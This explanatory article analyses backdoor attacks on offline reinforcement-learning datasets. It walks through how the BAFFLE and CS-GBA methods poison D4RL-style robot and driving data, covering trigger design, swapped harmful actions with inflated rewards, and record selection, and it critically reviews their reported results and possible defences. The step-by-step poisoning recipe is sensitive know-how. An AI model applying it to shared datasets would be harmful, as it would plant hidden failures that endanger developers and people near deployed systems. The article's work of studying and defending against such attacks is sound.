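# Backdoors hidden in offline reinforcement-learning datasets

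## How a policy is learned from recorded data, and where an attacker can enter

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act. The program takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the program takes no actions during training. It learns from a fixed set of experience recorded from another controller or a person, and attempts the real task only after training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, gives medical treatment as an example. Nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but the treatment histories of real patients already exist.

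Anyone who trains a policy on recorded data depends on the people who made and published that data. An attacker who alters part of it can plant a backdoor in the trained policy. The policy then behaves normally until a signal the attacker chose, called the trigger, appears in its observations. When the trigger appears, the policy acts badly or takes a specific action the attacker chose.

### The parts of a recorded walk

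Walker2D is a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to walk forward as fast as possible. At each timestep, its controller receives the *state*, 17 numbers that give the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and outputs an *action*, six numbers that drive the joints. The simulator then advances one step and returns a *reward*, which is larger the faster the robot moves forward. The rule that maps states to actions is called the *policy*, and nowadays it is usually a neural network.

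The state is the full condition of the world, and an *observation* is the part of it that reaches the controller. A driving program's camera image, for example, shows some of the road but not what is behind the lorry ahead. The difference hardly matters for Walker2D, and papers on backdoors often use the two words interchangeably, but the trigger is always part of the observation.

A *transition* is a record of one step, consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of transitions in an episode, which has at most 1,000 steps in Walker2D. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) present *BAFFLE* as the first study of backdoors in offline reinforcement learning. They trained nine ordinary policies on an untouched Walker2D dataset, and the best had an average return of 3,596, or about 3.6 per step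 if the robot stays on its feet for the whole episode.

### Q-values and the Bellman update

A lunge may earn the walker a high reward now and a fall one step later, so a policy that looks only at the next reward will do badly. Most offline algorithms deal with this through the *Q-value*. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. Later rewards count for a little less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (When researchers test a finished policy they usually set γ to 1, so the returns they report are plain sums.)

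The definition ties each step to the next one:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

In this equation, called the Bellman equation, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. If the next state depends on chance, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states. Each training update takes a transition from the dataset, computes the right-hand side with the current estimates, and moves the estimate on the left towards the result.

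Suppose a trajectory has only two steps. In state A the walker pushes off, gets a reward of 3 and arrives in state B. In B it swings its free leg forward, gets a reward of 4, and the episode ends. Let γ be 0.9 and every estimate start at zero. On the first pass Q(B, swing) becomes 4, since nothing follows it. Q(A, push) becomes 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3, because the old estimate for B was still zero. On the second pass Q(A, push) becomes 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, which is the right value. Information about rewards travels backwards through the trajectory, one step per pass. A false reward in one record can therefore distort the estimates for the steps that lead up to it, as well as the estimate for its own step.

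### Why missing actions look too good

To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently. Levine and colleagues describe this as a "what if" question, and the dataset often contains no direct answer. The neural network that estimates Q-values still outputs a number for every possible action, but that number is a guess for actions that were never recorded.

In the walker example, the dataset might contain no record of a kick in state B. A kick there would topple the robot and earn nothing, but the network might estimate its value at 10. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value would then kick, and the update for state A would give 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 instead of 6.6. When there are many unrecorded actions to choose from, the maximum tends to fall on one whose value is overestimated, so the errors are biased upwards. A learner that could act would try the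 kick, fall over, and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't test it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error* and demonstrated it using Hopper, a one-legged relative of Walker2D. One agent learned by acting for a million steps, while a second learned from the same stream of transitions with the same algorithm but never acted itself. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the offline learner received a million transitions from an expert. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

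Offline algorithms mostly respond by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, but at different points in the computation. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. With a strong enough penalty, the estimated value of the policy provably stays below its true value. In the example, CQL would lower the kick's value of 10, because no record supports it. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network to generate actions like those in the data, adjusts them slightly, and lets the policy choose only among the resulting actions.

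Implicit Q-learning (IQL), described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), avoids the guesses by computing Q-values only for recorded pairs of state and action. It estimates how good the better recorded actions are with an asymmetric regression, which gives Q-values above the current estimate more weight than those below it. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The policy then copies recorded actions, giving the most weight to the valuable ones. TD3+BC is a simpler method that takes TD3, an online learning algorithm, and adds one term to the policy update to pull the policy towards the recorded actions. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that this change was enough to match the best offline methods of the time.

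Behaviour cloning trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions. It ignores the rewards and does not estimate Q-values, so it avoids errors in them. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends it as a baseline for any offline problem. Its weakness is that mistakes can compound. One mistake can take a robot into a posture that nobody recorded, where the policy has nothing to copy and errs again. Levine and colleagues give a bound for this effect. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on states like those in the data, and the episode lasts H steps, the bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε, even if every recorded action was the best one. It would grow only with Hε if the learner could collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one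 in a thousand, ignoring constants, the first bound is 1,000 mistakes and the second is one. The first guarantees nothing, since it allows a mistake at every step. This compounding also suggests, but does not prove, that a brief trigger can do damage, because a few bad steps may be enough to put a walking robot in a position it cannot recover from.

All these methods protect against actions that the data lack, but not against false data. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *CS-GBA* that the methods implicitly assume a benign dataset. If an attacker adds a record in which the walker, with the trigger in its observation, kicks in state B and earns 10, then the kick is a recorded action with a recorded reward. How much a conservative algorithm still resists depends on how far the kick is from the actions in neighbouring records. Behaviour cloning does not use the rewards, so an attacker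 who edits only the rewards cannot affect it and must instead pair the trigger with the action. An attacker who does not know which algorithm the victim will choose therefore has good reason to edit observation, action and reward together.

### Who publishes the records, and who reuses them

The *BAFFLE* and *CS-GBA* experiments both use datasets from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), an open benchmark collection released with simulators for testing trained policies. Most of its datasets hold about a million steps. To make the Walker2D "medium" dataset, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online with the standard Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, stopped the training early, and recorded a million steps from the partly trained policy. A "random" version records an untrained policy, and a "medium-expert" version mixes in an expert's steps. The collection also covers mazes, driving, a robot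 arm in a kitchen, and a simulated hand for which people supplied 25 demonstrations per task.

D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline methods, according to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a library of the same name for sharing offline reinforcement-learning datasets, which the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation hosts 338 datasets with 55 million steps on the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for models and data. Any group can publish a dataset with one command, and three widely available training libraries load Minari datasets directly. The format has optional fields for the author, the algorithm that produced the data and a link to the generating code. It requires only an identifier and counts of episodes and steps, and the software fills in the counts automatically.

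A stranger's upload can therefore reach a trained policy in a few steps, and by more than one route, because the same data circulate in several versions. TensorFlow's *d4rl adroit pen* page, for instance, offers recordings of the D4RL robot hand in another file format. Comparing versions may not expose tampering, because legitimate versions normally differ too. When Younis and colleagues regenerated the data for D4RL's maze and manipulation tasks on current software, the new data did not match the old bit for bit, because the simulators had changed. For Walker2D, they recorded new agents altogether.

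Minari stores the random seeds and software versions behind each dataset, which could allow a better check. Someone who has the original policy can run it again and see whether it produces the same episodes. Younis and colleagues designed this for reproducibility, and its use against tampering is an inference. The check would fail for human demonstrations, which no seed can reproduce, and for datasets uploaded without the generating code, which an attacker would presumably leave out.

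### What the attacker controls

Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker can be anyone able to change a dataset before others download it, whether the original provider, a later maintainer or a person who uploads a dataset. Zhao and colleagues specify that the attacker can rewrite the state, action and reward of selected transitions, up to a fixed share of the dataset called the *poisoning rate*, but cannot change the training code, its settings or the environment. Gong and colleagues settled on a rate of 10 per cent, which is 100,000 of the million transitions in the Walker2D dataset. A poisoning rate can also count whole trajectories instead of transitions, and converting between the two rates requires knowing how many steps the attacker changed in each trajectory.

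The victim, a developer, carries out the remaining steps. They download the data, pick an algorithm, train a policy, perhaps fine-tune it on something else, and test it under ordinary conditions. They see a good return and deploy it. The tests don't include the trigger because only the attacker knows what it is.

Gong and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a quantity to minimise, summed over states:

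Σ Dist[π(s), πₙ(s)] + Σ Dist[π(s + δ), π_w(s)]

Here π is the poisoned policy, δ is the trigger, πₙ is a normal policy, and π_w is a policy with the lowest possible return. Dist measures how much two policies' action choices differ. The first sum is small when the poisoned policy behaves normally without the trigger, and the second is small when it behaves as badly as possible with the trigger. Experiments measure the first as the *clean return* and the second as the *triggered return*.

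This describes a *policy-level backdoor*, where the attacker accepts any actions that lower the return. An *action-level backdoor* is meant to make the policy take one chosen action, such as a hard left turn. A fall in return is a poor measure of this attack, since the chosen action may barely lower the return in some states. A better measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered trials in which the policy outputs the chosen action.

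In principle, the attacker does not need to know which algorithm the developer will use, though whether one poisoned dataset works against many algorithms has to be tested by experiment. The attacker does not need access to the environment either, because the dataset already contains a large sample of how the environment behaves, and the attacker can train on it offline. Gong and colleagues find harmful actions this way, by training a policy to minimise its return.

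Finally, the attacker must make the trigger appear while the policy is running. For a driving policy, Gong and colleagues suggest a small sign on the road, which seems feasible. Walker2D, a simulated robot, has no camera. Its trigger is a set of particular values among its 17 sensor readings, so an attacker would have to tamper with a physical robot's sensors or force its body into the right motion at the right moment. In a simulation, the experimenter can set the values directly. The results for simulated robots therefore show what a poisoned policy does when the trigger appears, but not how an attacker would deliver the trigger to a physical robot.

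### Backdoors and their neighbours

People easily confuse backdoors with two other attacks. One is poisoning a dataset to make every policy trained on it worse. The attacker needs no trigger and doesn't have to be present at deployment, but the damage lowers the clean return, so an ordinary test has a fair chance of catching it. The developer may not guess the cause, but will hesitate to deploy a walker that keeps falling over.

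An attacker can also leave the data alone and perturb the inputs of an honestly trained policy while it runs, a threat that Zhao and colleagues mention for online agents. This attack exploits mistakes that the policy makes anyway, and cleaning the training data would not help because it contains no tampered records. A backdoor requires work both before training and after deployment, but it gives the attacker a policy that passes ordinary tests and a trigger that can be fixed in advance, since training ties the bad behaviour to it.

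An odd value in the observation may disrupt even an unpoisoned policy to some extent. A drop in return under the trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that an unpoisoned policy loses less return when given the same trigger.

### Earlier backdoors, in online training

The first backdoors in reinforcement learning targeted agents that learn by acting. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted them by altering as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data and changing rewards along with it. The poisoned policies performed almost exactly like clean ones until the trigger appeared, and then did drastically worse. The method could either force a chosen action or cause general disruption. But it requires access to the training process, and later attacks of this kind, SleeperNets and the adversarial inception attacks, also assume some control over the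 training loop. Such an attacker can react to what the agent does as it learns. Someone who poisons a published dataset has to settle every edit before training starts, without knowing the algorithm or seeing the result. The 0.025 per cent of Kiourti and colleagues and the 10 per cent of Gong and colleagues are therefore not comparable, and the smaller figure gives no reason to expect that an offline attack could succeed with so little poisoned data.

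## The BAFFLE attack on robot-control and driving datasets

BAFFLE is a method for creating poisoned records that should plant a backdoor whichever offline algorithm the victim uses. Gong and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2022 and published the final version in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

### How the attacker writes a poisoned record

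The attacker needs harmful actions, but a dataset of competent walking contains few of them. BAFFLE gets them from the return-minimising policy mentioned earlier, which the attacker trains on the same dataset. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that builds on BAFFLE. The attacker trains the bad policy by flipping the sign of every reward, so that falling over scores better than walking, and then running an ordinary offline algorithm.

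These return-minimising policies perform very badly. On Walker2D, the one that Gong and colleagues selected had an average return of 137, against 3,596 for the best ordinary policy. On Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner that loses reward when it moves backwards, the selected policy's return was −374, so it presumably ran backwards. They selected the policy with the lowest measured return, and measuring a return requires a simulator. An attacker with only the data could still train such a policy but could not check how bad it was.

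With that policy in hand, the attacker picks transitions at random and alters each one in four steps:

1. Give the recorded state to the return-minimising policy and take the action it outputs.
2. Write the trigger into the recorded state.
3. Replace the recorded reward with a high one, namely the 75th percentile of all rewards in the clean dataset.
4. Put the result into the dataset in place of the original transition.

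Each altered record pairs the trigger with a harmful action and a good reward. Gong and colleagues write the triggered state as s + δ, but for the robots the attacker overwrites three velocity readings with fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged. Each value is the median of that reading in the clean data, so it looks ordinary on its own. The attacker sets the reward at the 75th percentile of the clean rewards, which is high enough to make the action attractive but not so high that many such records would look suspicious.

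Repetition could expose the attack even though the poisoned values are ordinary, but this is an inference and not a published result. In the Walker2D dataset, 100,000 transitions would share the same three velocities and the same reward to the last decimal, in data where exact repeats ought to be rare. Anyone who counted repeated values would probably notice. An attacker could avoid this by varying the numbers slightly.

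The procedure covers the state, the action and the reward, and leaves open what happens to the next state. Zhao and colleagues, in the notation for their own attack, keep the next state as recorded. If BAFFLE does the same, the Bellman update helps the attacker. For the altered record, training moves the estimate for the harmful action towards

r_high + γ · Q(s′, a′).

The target for the original record differs only in the reward. The harmful action gets credit for arriving in s′, the state that the sensible action reached, so its target is higher whenever r_high is larger than r. Since the attacker picks transitions at random, this is true for about three quarters of them. In the two-step walk from the previous section, pushing off in state A was worth 6.6. If the attacker replaces that record with a triggered kick and a reward of 5, the kick's value becomes 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6, although the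 kick would topple the robot before it got to state B.

### Why lowering rewards is not enough

A simpler attack would leave the actions unchanged, add the trigger to some good records, and lower their rewards. The policy would then learn that its usual action is a poor choice when the trigger is present.

Take state B, where the episode ends after one more action, so that an action's Q-value is just its reward. Suppose the clean data show three actions there. Swinging the leg earns 4, shuffling earns 3, and kicking earns 0 because the robot falls. The attacker adds the trigger to the swing records and cuts their reward to 1. No triggered record exists for the other two actions, so the network has to guess, and a natural guess is that the trigger makes no difference to them:

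| Action in state B | Without the trigger | Triggered, after lowering the swing's reward | Triggered, after BAFFLE adds a kick with reward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Shuffle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kick | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, the policy switches to shuffling, so it loses one point but the robot stays upright. To make the policy choose the kick, the attacker would have to push every better action below 0. Walker2D's actions are combinations of six continuous numbers, so there are infinitely many better actions.

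A conservative algorithm would resist change even more, because swinging is the only action recorded with the trigger present. The policy may well keep swinging for a reward of 1. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so it would not change at all.

Each poisoned record in BAFFLE makes one harmful action look like the best choice and leaves the other actions unchanged. Even a policy that only imitates the dataset learns to take the harmful action when it sees the trigger, because nearly every record that contains the trigger also contains a harmful action.

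### Four datasets and nine algorithms

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated robots and a simulated car. The robots are Half-Cheetah, Walker2D and Hopper. The first two have the same number of sensor readings and motors as each other, while Hopper has only 11 readings and three motors. The driving task, Carla-Lane, runs in the CARLA simulator. The policy receives a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels from the driver's position and must keep the car in its lane without hitting other vehicles.

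All four datasets come from D4RL. The Walker2D and Half-Cheetah datasets are the "medium" versions, each with a million transitions from a policy that had reached about a third of an expert's performance, according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The Hopper dataset is the "medium-expert" version, an even mix of medium and expert data with about two million transitions. Carla-Lane has 100,000. Poisoning 10 per cent of the transitions therefore means altering about 200,000 records for Hopper, 100,000 each for Walker2D and Half-Cheetah, and 10,000 for Carla-Lane.

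For the car, the trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the top-left corner of the image, covering 16 of its 2,304 pixels.

In the experiments, the victim trained agents with nine algorithms from an open-source library, using the library's own settings. The previous section described five of them: CQL, IQL, BCQ, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning. BEAR also restricts the policy to actions that the data support. AWAC copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. PLAS-P learns a compressed code for the recorded actions, has the policy choose within that code, and then slightly adjusts the resulting action. Offline SAC is the online algorithm Soft Actor-Critic run on a fixed dataset, with nothing added to stop it from overrating actions missing from the data.

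All nine faced the same attack, with no adjustment for the algorithm. Each result is the average return over 100 test episodes.

### Return without the trigger

The poisoned data did little harm to performance when the trigger was absent. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the average clean return fell by 9.6 per cent on Hopper, 0.3 per cent on Half-Cheetah, 3.0 per cent on Walker2D and 0.7 per cent on Carla-Lane, a mean of 3.4 per cent. Much of the Hopper figure comes from BEAR, which lost about 35 per cent there, though Gong and colleagues note that BEAR's results on Hopper vary a lot anyway. A loss of 3 per cent would give a developer no reason to suspect an attack, and in practice the developer would not see the loss, because they would have no clean version of the dataset to compare with.

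The BAFFLE paper also tests poisoning rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Clean return tended to fall as the rate rose, so the paper uses 10 per cent.

Some of this damage could come from the good records that the attacker deletes to make room. To test this, the researchers also poisoned the datasets by adding altered records and keeping all the originals. The clean losses at 10 per cent were then 8.7, 0.3, 5.6 and 0.6 per cent, and across all tasks and rates the two methods differed by only 0.9 per cent on average. Deleting a tenth of the honest data evidently does little harm. The researchers chose replacement because a dataset that has grown by 10 per cent is easier to spot. Replacing records also leaves the step count in a library like Minari unchanged.

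### Return with the trigger

During testing, the trigger appeared in one of two ways. Under the *distributed* schedule it flashed up for a single step at regular intervals, every 10, 20 or 50 steps. Under the *one-time* schedule it appeared once, at a random moment, and stayed for 5, 10 or 20 steps in a row. The average losses over the nine algorithms were:

| Trigger schedule | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
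|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step in every 50 | 28.3% | 12.9% | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| One step in every 20 | 39.2% | 23.4% | 29.9% | 17.2% |
| One step in every 10 | 45.8% | 36.2% | 59.9% | 20.1% |
| 5 steps in a row | 44.2% | 10.5% | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| 10 steps in a row | 47.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| 20 steps in a row | 63.2% | 53.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% |

A robot-control episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a one-step trigger every 50 steps adds up to about 20 steps, the same total as a single 20-step trigger. The 20-step trigger did two to four times as much damage. It also did more damage than a one-step trigger every 10 steps, which adds up to about 100 steps if the robot stays upright. Driving episodes average about 200 steps, so a one-step trigger every 10 steps adds up to about 20 steps there, and the 20-step trigger did more than twice as much damage.

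Twenty steps are 2 per cent of a robot's episode, so earning nothing during them would reduce the return by about 2 per cent. Most of a loss of 50 or 60 per cent must therefore come afterwards. This is probably because a robot can recover from one bad step when 49 normal ones follow, but 20 bad steps in a row leave it on the ground or in a posture the policy never learned to get out of.

The way BAFFLE chooses its harmful actions may also contribute to the difference. Gong and colleagues assume that the return-minimising policy's action is the worst one available in each state. But that policy was trained to minimise return over a sequence of its own actions, so its first action may cause a fall only if the policy stays in control for, say, ten steps. Under the distributed schedule, the normal policy takes over after one step and can recover, whereas a sustained trigger lets the whole sequence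 run. No experiment separates this explanation from the previous one.

### What the percentages measure

The losses in the table are not plain falls in return. Gong and colleagues rescale every return so that 0 is the return-minimising policy and 1 is the best clean policy, and then compute the relative change. The upper end of the scale cancels out, which leaves

loss = (clean return − triggered return) / (clean return − floor)

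where the floor is the return of the return-minimising policy. For TD3+BC on Walker2D, with the trigger present for 20 steps, that is (2,946 − 796) / (2,946 − 137), or 76.5 per cent. The plain fall would be 73 per cent, so for a competent policy the choice hardly matters.

When a policy already scores close to the floor, the formula turns a small drop in score into a large percentage loss. Offline SAC on Half-Cheetah fell from −300 to −325 when the trigger appeared. Because the floor is −374, the formula gives a loss of 25 / 74, or 33.8 per cent, even though the drop is only 25 points in a task where a good policy earns 4,700.

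Some of the published percentages also don't match the returns printed next to them. BEAR's return on Half-Cheetah fell from 4,100 to 1,773, a loss of 52 per cent by the formula, but the printed figure is 78.9. Correcting that entry would lower the Half-Cheetah average from 53.9 to about 51 per cent. The errors don't undermine the main result, but there are enough of them that the returns are a safer guide than the percentages.

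### Whether the trigger alone could do this

As a control, Gong and colleagues showed the trigger to policies trained on clean data, for one step in every 20. Those policies lost 3.3 per cent on average (4.0 per cent on the robots and 1.3 per cent on the car). Poisoned policies under the same schedule lost 27.4 per cent, so about seven eighths of their loss comes from the poisoned training.

This control covers only the mild schedule, not the one that produced the headline figures. Holding three velocity readings still for 20 consecutive steps is a much harsher disturbance than changing them for one. A hopping robot might fall over even without a backdoor if its readings show the leg moving at a constant speed while it is swinging back and forth. The result for short triggers makes it very likely that the backdoor accounts for a large part of the 63.2 per cent on Hopper, but finding the exact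 share would require running the same 20-step test on the clean policies.

Because real sensors are noisy, the researchers also tested whether the trigger has to be exact. They added small random errors to the robots' triggers and to every pixel of the car's image. The average performance loss only fell from 31.0 to 30.4 per cent, so the backdoor does not depend on an exact match. Some individual results changed more, in both directions. IQL on Walker2D lost 15.9 per cent instead of 34.7, while behaviour cloning on the same task lost 72.9 instead of 59.0.

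A tolerant trigger could also go off by accident during normal walking, because velocities near the median are common and three readings must sometimes be close to their medians at once. The small loss of clean return suggests that such accidents were rare or brief in these tests, at least on average.

### Is any algorithm immune?

Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine algorithms is immune. The returns behind that claim, first without the trigger and then with a 20-step trigger, are these:

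| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 2,117 → 891 | 4,201 → 1,150 | 3,278 → 1,044 | 31 → −54 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3,544 → 699 | 4,174 → 2,296 | 835 → 303 | 400 → 207 |
| BCQ | 3,331 → 1,552 | 4,635 → 2,025 | 2,883 → 1,185 | 221 → 23 |
| BEAR | 1,896 → 874 | 4,100 → 1,773 | 2,667 → 1,398 | 22 → −65 |
| CQL | 3,075 → 1,951 | 4,700 → 1,710 | 3,507 → 1,656 | 419 → 216 |
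| IQL | 3,570 → 858 | 4,451 → 1,586 | 1,629 → 724 | 420 → 379 |
| PLAS-P | 3,578 → 825 | 4,113 → 2,321 | 1,048 → 373 | −34 → −104 |
| Offline SAC | 496 → 497 | −300 → −325 | 756 → 461 | −16 → −135 |
| TD3+BC | 3,564 → 732 | 4,555 → 1,924 | 2,946 → 796 | 49 → −18 |
| *Return-minimising policy* | 252 | −374 | 137 | −143 |
| *Best clean policy* | 3,559 | 4,706 | 3,596 | 440 |

Offline SAC should not count for or against the claim. It never learned to hop or run, so the trigger had almost no performance to reduce on those tasks. The poison did not cause this failure, since Fu and colleagues had already found that offline SAC fails on clean data, with returns of 44.2 on the same Walker2D dataset, 32.9 on the same Hopper dataset and −0.3 on Carla-Lane. Trained online, the same algorithm reaches 4,592 on Walker2D.

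Leaving out that algorithm raises the average loss for all three robots. The published percentages for the other eight algorithms average about 71 per cent on Hopper, instead of 63.2, with smaller rises on the other two robots.

The driving result is weaker when algorithms that had not really learned to drive are excluded. Offline SAC had the largest loss on Carla-Lane, 94 per cent, but it went from a bad score to a worse one. Without it, the average loss drops from 47.4 to about 42 per cent. Four more algorithms had clean returns below 50, while the best policy earns 440. Among the four that had learned to drive (behaviour cloning, BCQ, CQL and IQL), the average loss was about 34 per cent. Gong and colleagues suggest that driving suffered less than the robot tasks because the patch covers under 1 per cent of the image, which makes it harder for the policy to learn. That seems plausible,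 but they did not test a larger patch.

IQL on Carla-Lane comes closest to being an exception. Its return fell from 420 to 379, a loss of 9.1 per cent as published and 7.3 per cent by the formula. This could be a weak backdoor or just noise, since the results give one average for each policy and no spread, and other entries move by several per cent in the wrong direction. CQL on Walker2D, for instance, gained 4.3 per cent when the trigger appeared every 50 steps. But IQL's return on Carla-Lane falls steadily as the trigger gets longer, from 420 to 402, 396 and 379, which looks more like a small real effect.

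On Hopper, IQL lost about 80 per cent of its return, so whatever protected it on the driving task was not a general property of the algorithm. The other algorithms that learned at least one task all lost a large part of their return on at least one dataset. If the claim means that no algorithm is safe on every dataset, it holds for these eight, but it does not mean that every policy trained on poisoned data ends up with a backdoor useful to an attacker.

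Conservatism seems to help a little. CQL had the smallest average loss of the eight algorithms, at 49.5 per cent with the 20-step trigger, while TD3+BC lost 61.9 per cent. Behaviour cloning lost 59.9 per cent, less than AWAC, BEAR, PLAS-P and TD3+BC, so Gong and colleagues' own averages don't support their claim that it is more vulnerable than the rest.

Later reruns of BAFFLE produced smaller effects. Zhao and colleagues trained CQL on poisoned Half-Cheetah data, and a 20-step trigger lowered the return only from 4,695 to 4,576. Wang and colleagues used six velocity readings instead of three and measured losses between 0 and 26 per cent with a 10-step trigger.

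### The reviewers' objections

The conference published a summary of the reviews along with the paper. The reviewers praised the new threat model and the breadth of the tests, and listed three concerns.

They called the technical novelty shallow because the return-minimising policy came from an earlier attack on two-player games, in which an opponent's moves serve as the trigger. Gong and colleagues acknowledged the borrowing, but replied that the earlier attacker could play unlimited games and planted the backdoor by imitation, whereas BAFFLE has only a fixed dataset and relies on altered rewards. They had also tried imitation, which cut the clean return on Walker2D by about 43 per cent, compared with an average of 3.0 per cent for BAFFLE. Altering the rewards therefore does seem to preserve clean performance better.

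The second concern was the lack of tests against recent defences. The paper had already tested fine-tuning and three standard detection methods, which mostly failed to remove or find the backdoors. In response, the researchers tested one more defence, which reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

The reviewers objected that the attack picks records at random rather than choosing those that would help the attacker most. The researchers replied that random selection leaves no pattern for a defender to find, but that a more careful choice might make the attack stronger. The experiments don't show that an attacker needs to poison 10 per cent of the data. That was the highest rate the researchers tried that kept the clean losses small, and they did not look for the lowest rate that works.

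The reply also describes sampling episodes, while the published algorithm samples single transitions, which it calls experiences. The difference matters for inspecting the data. Scattered alterations would affect about 100 transitions in a 1,000-step Walker2D trajectory and leave almost no long trajectory clean, whereas altering whole episodes would leave nine trajectories in ten untouched. Wang and colleagues altered whole episodes in their own attack.

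### Getting the trigger into a robot's sensors

Wang and colleagues are among the few to discuss how an attacker could produce such a trigger on a real machine. They list printed markers in front of a camera, false GPS or lidar signals (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and tampering with a few sensor channels. Of these, only sensor tampering applies to joint velocities. The attacker would need access to the robot's wiring or software for long enough to install something that can overwrite three readings on command.

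An attacker who can rewrite sensor readings may not need a backdoor, since feeding nonsense readings to a clean policy would very likely make the robot fall too. The backdoor still saves the attacker from having to work out a disturbance on the spot, because the three values are fixed in advance. Each value is also unremarkable on its own, so a fault log would show readings within their normal range.

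Real machines also have protections that the simulator lacks. Wang and colleagues mention tamper-evident hardware, duplicate sensors, estimates that combine several sensors, and detectors that reject physically inconsistent readings. The BAFFLE trigger looks vulnerable to the last of these. A robot's state contains both positions and velocities, and velocity is the rate at which position changes. If a velocity reading stays at its median for 20 steps while the joint angle speeds up and slows down, the two are inconsistent, and a few lines of code could detect the mismatch. This is an inference from the trigger's design, and nobody seems to have tested it.

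Pushing the robot until its real velocities match the chosen speeds would keep the readings consistent. But three parts of the body would have to reach those speeds at once while the robot is trying to walk, and hold them for 20 time steps for the strongest effect. The tolerance for noise makes this slightly easier, but it would still be difficult.

Wang and colleagues consider uploading poisoned data the more practical route, because a contributor can write the trigger into the records without touching the deployed system. This is enough to plant the backdoor, but to activate it, the trigger must still appear in the policy's observations while it runs.

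The driving task is closer to something an attacker could do, but the trigger in the experiment differs from the roadside sign that Gong and colleagues suggest. A real sign would enter the image at one point, grow, and slide out at the edge as the car passed, and its brightness would change with the weather. The patch in the experiment stays in the top-left corner at a constant size, much as a sticker on the camera's lens would. An attacker who can get to the parked car could attach such a sticker, which would then be visible in every frame, for far longer than the 20 steps in the tests. The poisoned policies learned the trigger in only one position, so whether they would respond to a white sign elsewhere in the image is an open question.

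## The CS-GBA attack on conservative algorithms

Zhao and colleagues described CS-GBA in a technical report in January 2026. They designed it to defeat conservative algorithms, above all CQL, which they consider the strongest defence against poisoned data. Like BAFFLE, CS-GBA combines a trigger, a harmful action and a good reward, but it changes how the attacker picks the trigger, the action and the records to alter. The attacker no longer picks records at random, a feature of BAFFLE that its reviewers objected to. CS-GBA alters 5 per cent of the transitions, half BAFFLE's rate.

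### Choosing records by temporal-difference error

The attacker first trains a Q-network on the clean dataset. This network is a proxy for the victim's, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker then uses it to compute a *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, for every transition:

δ = | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In the two-step walk from the first section, pushing off in state A earned 3 and led to state B, which was worth 4. If the proxy valued the push at 5, the TD error would be |3 + 0.9 × 4 − 5| = 1.6. After training, most errors should be small, and the large ones occur at steps whose outcome the proxy still predicts badly. The attacker ranks all transitions by this error and alters the top 5 per cent.

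The idea comes from prioritised experience replay, which speeds up ordinary training by replaying high-error records more often. Training minimises the squared error, so a record with twice the error changes the network's weights about twice as much. But this reasoning applies to records that are left unaltered. CS-GBA overwrites the state, the action and the reward, which gives the record a new TD error that depends largely on the false reward, so a record that had a large error before the change may not have one afterwards.

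Zhao and colleagues also expect the poison to spread backwards through the Bellman update. But in the records they write, no transition leads into a triggered state, because the preceding record keeps its original next state. The false value can therefore reach earlier steps only indirectly, because the network gives similar states similar values. These are inferences from the method's description. They weaken the justification for the selection rule, but the experiments below suggest that it sometimes works in practice.

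### A trigger that breaks a correlation

BAFFLE sets three velocities to their medians, but CS-GBA changes only one number in the state. The attacker computes the correlation between every pair of state features, picks a feature that correlates strongly with others, and sets it to its 95th percentile in the clean data.

Suppose a walker's knee bends quickly when, and only when, its hip swings forward. A record with a fast knee and a still hip then combines two ordinary readings in an unusual way. A filter that checks each feature's range would accept the record, but a network could learn to recognise the combination. The trigger would be less distinctive in states where the hip is swinging fast, since a high knee velocity is normal there.

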